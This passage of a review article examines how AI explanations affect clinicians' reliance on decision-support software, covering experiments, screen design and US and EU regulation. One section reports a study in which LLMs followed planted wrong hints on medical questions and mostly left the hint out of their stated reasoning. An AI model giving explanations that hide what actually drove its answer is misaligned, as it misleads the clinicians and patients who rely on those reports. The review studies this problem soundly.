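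| Passage, with a more accurate AI and a dangerous treatment | 2% | 80% | 600 minutes | 9.6 minutes |

By this reasoning, a clinician who skims a paragraph of reasons may be using their time sensibly. The third row is more worrying. As an AI improves, each check becomes less worthwhile, so clinicians may miss more of the remaining errors unless checking also takes less time. False alarms lower the limit too. If the check in the first row also led clinicians to reject 5% of right advice, and each rejection also lost 60 minutes, they would lose an average of 2.7 minutes per case and the limit would fall to 2.1 minutes.

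People do seem to weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the benefit. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) ran five maze experiments with 731 people and a simulated AI. Compared with the AI's answer alone, explanations reduced over-reliance on harder mazes but not on easy ones. Over-reliance was also lower when the explanation was easier to follow or a correct answer earned more money. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that many earlier experiments found no benefit because checking the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task.

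A similar problem appeared in a pilot study of clinical writing, *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026). Three physicians reviewed AI-drafted reports on 24 cases, and reviewing the drafts took about as long as writing the reports themselves. The study attributes this to physicians' professional responsibility to check everything, however accurate the AI is.

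Many more people look at evidence when it is easy to reach. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 lay people saw an AI's verdicts on factual claims and decided whether to use them or do more research. Two documents for each claim were one click away on the same page. Of the participants, 64% opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any. Warren and colleagues contrast this with earlier studies, where 10 to 28% of people clicked links to outside pages. Clinicians may open fewer documents than these participants, whom the researchers paid to judge an AI.

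Written explanations also seemed to replace some of this reading. Among participants who saw no explanation, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that saw different kinds of explanation. Participants found the explanations helpful, but the researchers detected no effect on trust or on how often people used the AI's verdicts. Because everyone had access to the documents, the study can't show how much the documents improved decisions.

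### Whether the stated reasons produced the answer

A textual explanation may also be unfaithful, meaning that it misdescribes how the model reached its answer. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi et al., 2026) tested the faithfulness of explanations from GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 medical exam questions. Each model gave an answer and up to five reasoning steps, and quoted the part of the question supporting each step. The researchers then blanked out one quoted part at a time and asked the question again. Only about 10% of these removals changed the answer.

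The other 90% of the steps may still have played a part. If five findings point to the same diagnosis, a doctor who uses all five would still reach it with four. The same redundancy could explain an odd result in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026), which tested six mostly smaller models. Removing a clinical concept that the model had cited changed the answer 23.3% of the time overall, 21% when the answer was correct and 40% when it was wrong. Bolla and colleagues suspect that models reach many correct answers through shortcuts. Another possible explanation is that easy questions contain more clues than a model needs.

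Afolabi and colleagues got a result that is harder to dismiss when they added a hint to each question naming a wrong option as the correct answer. The models chose that option 74 to 85% of the time, and their accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. GPT-5 and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations, and Claude mentioned it about half the time. When an explanation left out the hint, the reader saw reasons for the answer but not what had evidently produced it. A mistaken diagnosis in a referral letter might have a similar effect, although the researchers tested only explicit hints. Another irrelevant cue, the position of the correct answer in earlier examples, did not mislead the models.

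Fok and Weld consider faithfulness less important than verifiability for a single decision. Someone can guess the answer to a puzzle and work out the proof afterwards, and others can still use the proof to check the answer. A faithful explanation may be too complicated to check. It may also accurately describe how the model reached a wrong answer, as *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* points out, and readers may still accept that answer. Faithfulness matters more for predicting where else a model will fail. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) calls faithfulness the clearest gap in current evaluations and argues for scoring it separately, because a model can be correct for reasons other than those it states.

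### Fluent reasons for right and wrong answers

An LLM can write plausible reasons for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one, so its reasons give little help to a reader who can't check them. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested this in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* with 125 people who had finished high school. The participants judged an LLM's answers to difficult maths, physics and chemistry problems, half of which the LLM had got wrong. The researchers wanted people who could follow the reasoning but not solve the problems, and clinicians working outside their specialty might be in a similar position.

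| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points |
| Arguments for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points |
| Summary of the LLM's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points |
| The LLM's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points |

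Palod and colleagues conclude that only arguments for and against an answer help people tell right answers from wrong ones, and that the other explanations persuade people whether or not the answer is right. In their data, however, full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by almost 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged, so it widened the gap between the two as much as the two-sided arguments did. People accepted the fewest wrong answers when they saw the two-sided arguments. But each percentage comes from about 100 judgements, which gives a margin of error of around 14 points for comparing two displays, so most of these differences could be due to chance.

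Participants rated the one-sided arguments helpful most often (83% of the time), but they also accepted more wrong answers with them than with any other display. Łajewska and Balog (2026) likewise found in *Trust Me on This* that people's trust in RAG answers did not always match the answers' objective quality.

Displayed reasoning may also encourage deference. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* argues that written steps resemble an expert thinking aloud, so readers may replace their own judgement with the AI's instead of treating it as one more piece of evidence. It cites a study in which some participants, shown explanations that contradicted known medical facts, concluded that "the model must know something I don't". However, the argument is largely theoretical, and people don't always find displayed reasoning impressive. Participants in a study by Palod and colleagues rated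 the full reasoning as the least helpful explanation.

### Experience and colleagues

Much of a clinician's trust does not come from explanations. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) distinguishes three sources of trust: a person's general disposition, the situation and what they have learned. In an example from *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, the owner of a coffee machine that starts on time only half the mornings will not trust it much, whatever is written in the manual. Most of the intensive care staff interviewed by Rahman and colleagues said that their trust came from repeated use. Clinicians also learn from their colleagues' experience. A doctor who hears that a tool missed two brain bleeds last month learns something about its reliability that isn't in a written explanation of today's case.

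*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025) reviews the argument that doctors already trust and prescribe many drugs, such as paracetamol and metformin, because the drugs work, although nobody fully understands how.

Fok and Weld would accept the same reasoning for AI. If a person is usually right 60% of the time and the AI 99.999%, they consider it appropriate for an uncertain person to follow the AI, even in the rare case where it turns out to be wrong. Under the usual definition, following the AI in that case would be over-reliance. Fok and Weld instead judge the decision by what the person could have known at the time. This seems fairer to clinicians, but it requires reliable estimates of how accurate both the clinician and the AI are on similar cases.

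### Large effects and exposed errors

Some studies find that explanations help a lot. In the maze experiments and the factual questions, the explanation let people check the AI's answer, as Fok and Weld's argument predicts. In other studies, the AI was more accurate than the people using it, so anything that made them agree with it more often also made them right more often. This probably explains much of the benefit lay people got from LLM text when judging moles.

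A patient still benefits from a correct diagnosis even if the doctor accepted it for a poor reason. Fok and Weld's first premise is therefore too strong as a claim about decisions in general, and works better as a claim about telling right advice from wrong. They acknowledge that explanations can raise performance by persuading people to follow an AI that does better than they do, but doubt that someone who follows it blindly provides any real oversight.

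Showing physicians the evidence behind an AI's answers also doesn't guarantee that the two together will outperform either one alone. The CORA experiment's counts imply that CORA alone was right in 644 of 736 decisions (87.5%), about five percentage points more than the physicians who saw its answers and passages.

Another objection is that explanations can expose errors, as some saliency maps did in the chest X-ray study. Palod and colleagues' results suggest that text can too, since reasoning that seemed poor was apparently a useful warning. When participants found the full reasoning unhelpful, they accepted only 36% of answers and judged 67% of them correctly. When they found it helpful, they accepted 87% and judged 56% correctly.

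But this works only if wrong answers come with visibly worse reasons, which is less likely with an LLM that writes well about everything. A bad explanation also doesn't prove that the advice is wrong. A clinician who notices one may reject a correct recommendation or have to work out the answer from scratch, in which case the AI has saved no time.

### Checking a source, its interpretation and its application

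Ashoo raised a more serious problem for verification interfaces, which is that a recommendation can be wrong for the patient even when every claim is correct. Suppose the software in the prostate cancer case now recommends radiotherapy with two years of hormone therapy, and every claim matches the guideline. The patient also has severe heart failure, which the software never mentions. Hormone therapy may make his heart disease worse, and he may not live long enough to benefit from a long course. A display that checks each claim would not reveal the problem, because the software made no claim about his heart failure.

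Clinicians therefore need to check three things:

| What to check | Question | In the invented case | What the clinician needs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Source | Does the passage exist, and is it current? | The current guideline contains a passage on hormone therapy. | The passage and its date |
| Interpretation | Does the passage support the claim? | It recommends two to three years for high-risk disease. | The full sentence and enough context to see which patients it covers |
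| Application | Should it decide this patient's treatment? | His heart failure may outweigh the benefit. | Knowledge of the patient and the alternatives |

A good interface can reduce the first check to seconds and make the second much quicker. The third takes longer because the relevant facts may be anywhere in the patient's record, or only in the clinician's memory of a conversation.

These checks resemble the steps of evidence-based medicine that Blackman and Veerapen describe, in which doctors find the best evidence, appraise it critically and apply it. They argue that doctors can do this without an explanation of the AI's reasoning, for example by comparing a patient with the people in the training data. That is right in principle, but doctors may not act on the comparison. In the multiple myeloma experiment, most of the doctors who had followed the model did not act on it.

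A textual explanation could be more useful for the third check than for the other two if it stated what the recommendation depends on. For example, "This assumes that he is fit enough for two years of hormone therapy" gives the clinician something specific to check. A paragraph on how hormone therapy deprives the cancer of testosterone would help less, because it is equally true for patients who shouldn't have the treatment.

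### When trust should barely change

An explanation may warrant only a small rise in trust. In *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, Jessica Hullman describes work with Ziyang Guo and Berk Ustun on what makes an explanation valuable. They argue that it should help a person learn about whatever the decision depends on, such as whether the patient will recover. Many explanations only rearrange information that was already in the case and the prediction. A perfect reasoner would learn nothing from these explanations, although a human might notice a previously overlooked detail.

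How much trust should rise depends on how much more often an explanation appears with right advice than with wrong advice. In an invented example, an AI is right 80% of the time. It produces a convincing paragraph for 90% of its right recommendations and 80% of its wrong ones. After reading a convincing paragraph, a clinician should put the chance that the advice is right at

(0.8 × 0.9) / (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.8) ≈ 82%

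That is only two percentage points higher than before. If convincing paragraphs were equally common with right and wrong advice, the chance would stay at 80%.

Now suppose the software finds a passage that fully supports 90% of the right recommendations but only 20% of the wrong ones. Finding such a passage should raise the estimated chance that a recommendation is right to about 95%, and finding none should lower it to 33%. The larger rise in trust is justified here, but only for clinicians who confirm that the passage supports the recommendation. Those who only check whether a passage is present lose most of this information, because the software can attach a citation to almost any recommendation.

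Some clinicians initially trust a good AI too little. Figures on how often it has been right would give them a better reason for more trust than a written explanation would, because a mistake could just as easily have come with such an explanation.

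## What the evidence implies for the design and regulation of decision support

A busy clinician may have only a minute or two to consider an AI recommendation. The experiments suggest that the screen should mainly show evidence the clinician can check in that time, with the AI's written reasons available but less prominent. None of the trials described so far tested such a screen in full, so the design below combines findings from separate studies and fills some gaps with guesswork.

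### A redesigned screen for the prostate cancer case

Suppose the recommendation for the invented patient has both earlier problems: hormone therapy for six months instead of two to three years, and no mention of his severe heart failure.

The oncologist first sees the patient's details and two empty fields, one for the treatment she plans and one for its length. She enters radiotherapy with 24 months of hormone therapy. Only then does the software show its recommendation, with this table below it:

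| Claim or assumption | Evidence |
| --- | --- |
| Hormone therapy should last six months. | Guideline, section 6.3: "In high-risk disease, continue hormone therapy for two to three years." |
| **Not checked:** He is fit enough for hormone therapy. | Cardiology letter: severe heart failure. |
| The cancer is high-risk. | Pathology report: Gleason score 9. |
| Radiotherapy with hormone therapy is a standard treatment. | Guideline, section 6.3: "Offer radiotherapy with hormone therapy in high-risk disease." |

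The length of treatment comes first because it directly affects what the patient receives and because the oncologist's plan differs from the software's. The row has no warning because the automatic check missed the mistake. This is realistic because the Munich software missed about half of the false facts in three of its four question sets. The oncologist can still see the conflict with the guideline.

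For the same reason, the screen has no green ticks. A tick beside the six-month claim would suggest she could skip the sentence that exposes the mistake.

The second row covers the heart failure, which claim-by-claim checking alone would miss. To produce it, the software has to list the assumptions behind its recommendation and search the record for anything that casts doubt on them. In this case, the oncologist would probably speak to a cardiologist before prescribing hormone therapy.

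A button labelled "Reasons" opens the paragraph about relapse, testosterone and side effects. She doesn't need it to find either problem.

### The evidence for each choice, and its cost

The best evidence for showing sources is an experiment by Kim and colleagues, in which sources alone helped lay people tell right answers from wrong ones. Showing the passage itself makes more work for the developer, who has to keep a library of guidelines up to date, and for the clinician, who has to read the passage. The software should highlight enough text to cover the dose, the duration and the type of patient, since LLMs often quote too little.

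A genuine passage can also rest on weak research. According to Fierce Healthcare, OpenEvidence's EvidenceGrade feature gives the evidence for a claim a letter grade. The grade is quick to read, but strong research can still be irrelevant to the patient, and a clinician can't easily check how the software arrived at the grade.

Marking claims that the software could not check shows clinicians which ones to check themselves, but this stops working if too many claims are marked. CORA, the dermatology system, found sufficient evidence for fewer than half of its test questions. If that were typical, most answers would carry a mark, and clinicians might learn to ignore it.

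When the missing information is about the patient, the software can prompt the clinician for it. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports on a framework that raised how often one model produced an appropriate clarifying question from less than 8% of the time to 97%. Another model went from never producing one to doing so about 74% of the time. Each question takes the clinician's time, so the software should prompt only when the answer could change the treatment.

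The case for putting treatment-changing claims first is mostly common sense, because clinicians who run out of time will have read the top of the list. Identifying those claims is harder. The software could remove each claim in turn and check whether the recommendation changes, but in tests by Afolabi and colleagues, removing a quoted finding changed an LLM's answer only about 10% of the time. Specialists could more simply decide in advance that drugs, doses, durations and contraindications come first, but a decisive claim of some other kind could then end up at the bottom, where the clinician may not reach it.

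Support is mixed for asking clinicians for their judgement before showing them the AI's advice, since early advice may do both more good and more harm. One risk of waiting is that clinicians anchor on their own opinion. *Calibrating Reliance*, by Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini, describes clinicians who underuse AI for this reason, as well as others who rely on it too much. Entering a plan also takes time. A hospital could ask for one in a random tenth of cases, which would take a tenth of the time and still let it measure how often clinicians change their minds.

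Explanations on request are easy to provide, and half of the intensive care staff whom Rahman and colleagues interviewed wanted explanations to be optional. Showing explanations only on request should also limit how much they increase agreement with wrong advice. This is an inference, because the experiments that found this effect showed explanations to everyone in the explanation group. The clinicians who choose to open an explanation may be the least certain and the easiest to persuade.

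A more radical design, "Evaluative AI", leaves out the recommendation and instead gives evidence for and against the options a person is considering. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) found that this did not improve decisions compared with no AI or with other kinds of AI support. People using it also took significantly longer than those who saw only recommendations. The underlying model was right 75% of the time, so a more accurate one might give a different result, but for now there is little reason to remove the recommendation.

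### Showing how the AI did on similar cases

For claims that no passage can confirm, such as a prognosis, the software can still show how often it has been right. Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, tested several ways of doing this with 272 American adults from an online recruitment site. The participants, who were not chosen for medical expertise, read a short table of facts about a person, such as age, job and education, and guessed whether the person earned more than $80,000 a year.

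After ten practice guesses, each participant made 40 for a bonus. One group worked alone, while the others saw predictions from a model that was right in 32 of the 40 cases.

| Shown to participants | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| No AI | 78.0% |
| Prediction alone | 79.0% |
| Prediction, after being told that the AI is right 80% of the time | 79.6% |
| Prediction and the AI's confidence in it | 82.5% |
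| Prediction, overall accuracy and accuracy on similar cases | 81.5% |

To get the figures for similar cases, the researchers trained a second model to predict where the AI would be wrong. This model sorted people into groups with similar characteristics, and the screen showed how often the AI had been right for the person's group, for example "82.5%".

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without AI. Results with the similar-cases and overall-accuracy displays differed by just 1.9 percentage points, which is within the margin of error of around 3.4 points for groups of about 54 people. This difference is too small to conclude that similar cases help and overall accuracy doesn't. Participants also learned after every guess whether they had been right, so they could work out the AI's overall accuracy for themselves. Clinicians seldom get such quick feedback and might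 benefit more from being told the AI's overall accuracy.

The researchers also chose the AI's eight mistakes so that four had misleadingly high reliability figures. In those four cases, participants who saw the AI's confidence or its accuracy on similar cases were more likely to follow the wrong prediction than participants who saw the prediction alone. They were less likely to follow it in the other four, where the figures were suitably low. Participants evidently used the figures, but doing so helped only when the figures were informative.

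*Beyond Confidence Scores* (2026), an article by the same research group, applies what appears to be the same experiment to physicians. According to its abstract, information about similar cases was especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident. That is hard to reconcile with the original results for such errors. Participants shown accuracy on similar cases followed the AI slightly less often than those shown confidence scores, but the difference was not significant, and both groups did worse than people who saw only the prediction.

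Showing clinicians how often the system was right in similar cases is still worth testing, since "right in 40 of 50 patients like this one" is easy to understand. The display should include the number of patients, because the same percentage is less certain when it comes from fewer of them. With 40 right out of 50, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 67% to 89%, while with 8 out of 10 the range is 49% to 94%, which is too wide to be much use. A narrow definition of "similar" makes the figure more relevant but leaves fewer patients to base it on.

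### Marking uncertain steps

The reliability of an LLM's answer may vary from sentence to sentence, and a single confidence score can hide that variation. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) compared three levels of detail in expressing uncertainty. The 192 participants were American adults with university degrees and experience of LLMs but no medical job. Each answered eight difficult medical questions with help from GPT-4o-mini, which was wrong on four of them. Participants could open links in the answer or search the web.

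Of the four groups, one saw no uncertainty information, one saw a single score for the whole answer, and one saw uncertain words shaded red. The fourth saw a diagram that split the answer into a central claim and arguments for and against it, each with its own uncertainty score.

The diagram led participants to check outside sources less often. They clicked links on 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% without uncertainty information, and searched the web on 24.7%, compared with 34.2%. Their accuracy hardly changed (64.6%, compared with 65.7%).

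People who saw the diagram searched the web on 33.9% of questions when the LLM was wrong and 15.7% when it was right. Without uncertainty information, people checked right and wrong answers about equally often. The drop in checking may therefore be less worrying, since people seem to have skipped checks mostly on answers that didn't need them. The diagram also laid out arguments on both sides, which the other displays did not, so the uncertainty scores may not have caused the change.

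Shading individual words looks like a worse choice. It raised agreement with wrong answers from 51.7% to 57.3%, about as much as it raised agreement with right ones (from 82.7% to 88.6%). None of the displays significantly changed accuracy.

The results suggest that a clinical display should mark whole claims and keep the evidence visible beside them. Clinicians who decide from the marks that they don't need to look elsewhere could then still check the claims against that evidence.

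### VERDICT, which combines explanation with verification

The redesigned screen needs software that can list its own assumptions and find the facts that would change its advice. LLMs do this poorly, but a system called VERDICT does it for a narrower task, deciding whether a patient is eligible for a clinical trial. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) describes how it works:

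1. An LLM breaks the trial's entry criteria into small conditions, each linked to the original text.
2. The LLM searches the patient's record for each condition. It marks the condition "observed" if the record settles it, "imputed" if a preset rule fills the gap, and "unresolved" otherwise.
3. A solver, which is a program that works out whether a set of logical conditions can all be true, decides whether the patient is eligible.
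4. The solver also finds the smallest set of facts that would reverse the decision.
5. The LLM writes a rationale from these results.

For example, a trial might accept only patients with stage IV cancer and healthy kidneys. If the patient has stage III cancer and no recent kidney test, a preset rule might assume that the kidneys are healthy. The rationale would cite the record for the cancer stage, disclose the assumption about the kidneys, and state that the patient would become eligible if the cancer progressed to stage IV.

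A clinician can verify the parts of this rationale. It is also faithful to the decision, because the solver's result determines both the rationale and the decision. When the researchers edited patients' records to remove the reasons that LLM-based systems gave for rejection, the systems changed their decisions only 27 to 65% of the time. Some of the failures may be due to bad edits, since a clinician judged about 80% of a sample of the edits to be valid.

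The solver can't correct a fact that the LLM has misread. On 363 pairs of patients and trials, the answer from VERDICT using GPT-5-mini differed from the official one 59 times. Ten of these errors came from misreading the text and 31 from the handling of missing information. An oncologist who sees "no kidney test, assumed normal" can question that assumption, which is an advantage over a confident yes or no. However, the patient records were synthetic and tidier than most hospital records.

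The evidence that clinicians like these rationales comes from one clinician, who compared VERDICT with each of two LLM-based systems on 16 pairs. VERDICT won 13 comparisons and tied three against one system, and won 11, tied two and lost three against the other.

The 13 wins and three ties include four pairs that the researchers deliberately chose because only the other system's decision matched the reference answer. The clinician rated VERDICT's rationale at least as useful even in those four. An LLM panel produced the reference answers, so some may be wrong, but the result suggests that a well-organized rationale can appeal to a clinician when the decision is mistaken. VERDICT's developers warn that its structured rationales may look authoritative despite subtle errors in reading the record.

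### CrossCover, a separate checker

Another option is to leave the AI tool unchanged and check its answers with a second product. MDCalc, known for its medical calculators, argues that a language model can make serious mistakes on seemingly simple tasks such as calculating a risk score.

One article opens with a resident who wants to send a 65-year-old man home after a head injury. She says he is at low risk under the Canadian CT Head Rule and so doesn't need a scan. But the rule counts an age of 65 or over as a high-risk feature. A screen that showed his age beside the rule's cutoff would make the mistake obvious.

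MDCalc's CrossCover sits between the clinician and a generative AI tool. Yesil (2026) reports in *MDCalc CrossCover Verifies Clinical Generative AI* that CrossCover removes patient-identifying information from questions sent to the AI. A feature called CrossCheck then compares the AI's answer with established medical evidence. Yesil points out that CrossCover adds a step to clinicians' work and depends on the quality of its databases.

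Yesil gives no figures on how many errors CrossCheck catches or how often it raises false alarms, and a hospital would need both to judge the product. An outside checker could be better than asking an LLM to check itself if it draws on different sources and so makes different mistakes, but one that relies on a similar LLM may miss the same errors. Automatic checkers do catch some errors, so an expert quoted in Managed Healthcare Executive overstates the problem in warning that using AI to check AI means "cross-checking hallucinations rather than catching them". Still, they miss enough that the clinician needs to see the evidence. An ordinary calculator can check a risk score without a second LLM.

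### The US test of independent review

In the United States, letting clinicians check a recommendation can affect whether software counts as a medical device at all. Section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in 2016, exempts decision support software that meets four conditions:

- It does not process or analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from diagnostic tests or monitoring equipment.
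- It displays or analyses medical information, such as patient records or guidelines.
- It supports health professionals' decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment, or makes recommendations to them.
- It enables those professionals to independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that the developer does not intend them to rely primarily on the recommendations.

Software that reads chest X-rays fails the first condition for the exemption, however well it explains its output. A system that uses guidelines to answer questions, like UroBot, could qualify. The exemption covers only advice to professionals, so software for patients could not qualify.

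The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, revised its guidance on this test in January 2026. It recommends that developers meet the last condition by stating the software's purpose, its intended users and patients, and the information it needs. They should also describe in plain language how the software reaches its recommendations, what data it relies on and how it performed in validation. The software should show the clinician the relevant facts about the patient and flag any missing or unusual data. Software for time-critical decisions generally doesn't qualify, because the clinician would have no time to review anything.

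Much of this is general information about the software. In the multiple myeloma experiment, such information changed physicians' opinions of a model more than their decisions. Mingels and Penders (2026) analysed interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The experts emphasized technical characteristics and performance figures, while the clinicians wanted to know how to use and act on the output.

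The facts about the patient are more useful, especially when shown beside the relevant guideline sentence. A developer could follow the FDA's recommendations and still put that sentence deep in a long document, which would make review possible but unlikely.

One change in the FDA's 2026 guidance fits the evidence fairly well. The 2022 version treated software as a device if it gave a single specific recommendation rather than a list of options. The FDA now says it does not intend to enforce device requirements when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. In the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, a list seemed to make radiologists follow wrong advice more often, whereas the FDA's old approach was based on the assumption that a list would leave more of the decision to the clinician.

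The legal test concerns what the developer intends and what the software allows. It does not require evidence that clinicians catch mistakes, and software that meets all four conditions never goes through FDA device review. A stronger test would have clinicians use the actual screen, with errors planted in some recommendations, and measure how many errors they catch, how much correct advice they reject and how long they take. This would cost developers more than writing a description of an algorithm, but the FDA could require it only for software that advises on dangerous treatments.

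### Transparency and human oversight in the EU AI Act

In the European Union, software that informs diagnosis or treatment decisions for individual patients is generally regulated as a medical device, even if it lets clinicians review the evidence. Most such software needs an assessment by an outside body. Software that needs this assessment and uses AI is also "high-risk" under the EU AI Act of 2024, which adds further requirements.

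Article 13 of the EU AI Act, on transparency, requires developers to design a high-risk system so that the organization using it can interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and limitations, any features that help explain its output and, where relevant, its performance for particular groups of people. The article does not require a written reason for each recommendation.

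Article 14 covers human oversight and comes closer to addressing appropriate reliance. The people who oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override that output, and remain aware of automation bias, which the article names explicitly. Awareness may not be enough, though, since even the AI-trained physicians in the *NEJM AI* trial did much worse when the advice contained errors.

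| | US exemption | EU AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Purpose | Decides whether software is a medical device | Sets requirements for high-risk AI |
| What the clinician must be able to do | Independently review the basis for a recommendation | Interpret the output, recognize its limits and override it |
| Evidence beside each claim | Not specifically required | Not specifically required |

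Articles 13 and 14 of the Act do not yet apply to AI in medical devices. The Act originally set 2 August 2027 as the date they would apply, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this to 2 August 2028 at the latest. A December 2025 proposal would move medical devices to a part of the Act under which these articles would not apply directly. Developers should therefore check the current consolidated text before planning around either date.

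### Who pays for checking

The developer of a product chooses how much checking clinicians have to do. If a display takes one extra minute to check per recommendation and a doctor sees 30 recommendations a day, checking takes an extra half hour a day. Unless the hospital plans for this, the doctor will have to work longer, see fewer patients or skip the checks. A hospital comparing two products should therefore compare checking time as well as price, and could ask each developer how long clinicians take to verify a typical recommendation.

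Article 26 of the EU AI Act puts some of this burden on the hospital. Organizations that use high-risk AI must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The article doesn't mention time, but 20 seconds per recommendation is hardly enough for a doctor to oversee the system.

In the United States, a patient harmed by wrong AI advice can sue the doctor for malpractice, and the case usually depends on whether a reasonably competent doctor would have acted differently. A display that shows the relevant guideline beside the AI's advice helps the doctor catch a mistake, but it also makes it harder for the doctor to defend missing one. The developer could argue that the doctor had everything needed to reject the advice.

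That argument is fair if the conflict was in the top row of the screen, but much weaker if the doctor would have had to open 33 references or search a 100-page guideline to find it. Courts and hospitals could use the same planted-error tests to tell these situations apart. If most competent clinicians miss an error on a particular screen, the design deserves much of the blame.

European patients will also have a clearer claim against developers. A new EU product liability directive explicitly covers software, including AI, and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. An injured patient will have to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the developer was negligent.

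Clinicians may still feel exposed. In the interviews that Mingels and Penders analysed, clinicians largely left trust and accountability to institutions, yet reported limited legal and organizational support for dealing with errors or uncertainty. A hospital could help by stating in writing which recommendations clinicians must check, giving them time to do it, and providing a way to report mistakes. It could also log what the screen showed when the clinician decided, so that a later investigation can establish whether the evidence was displayed.
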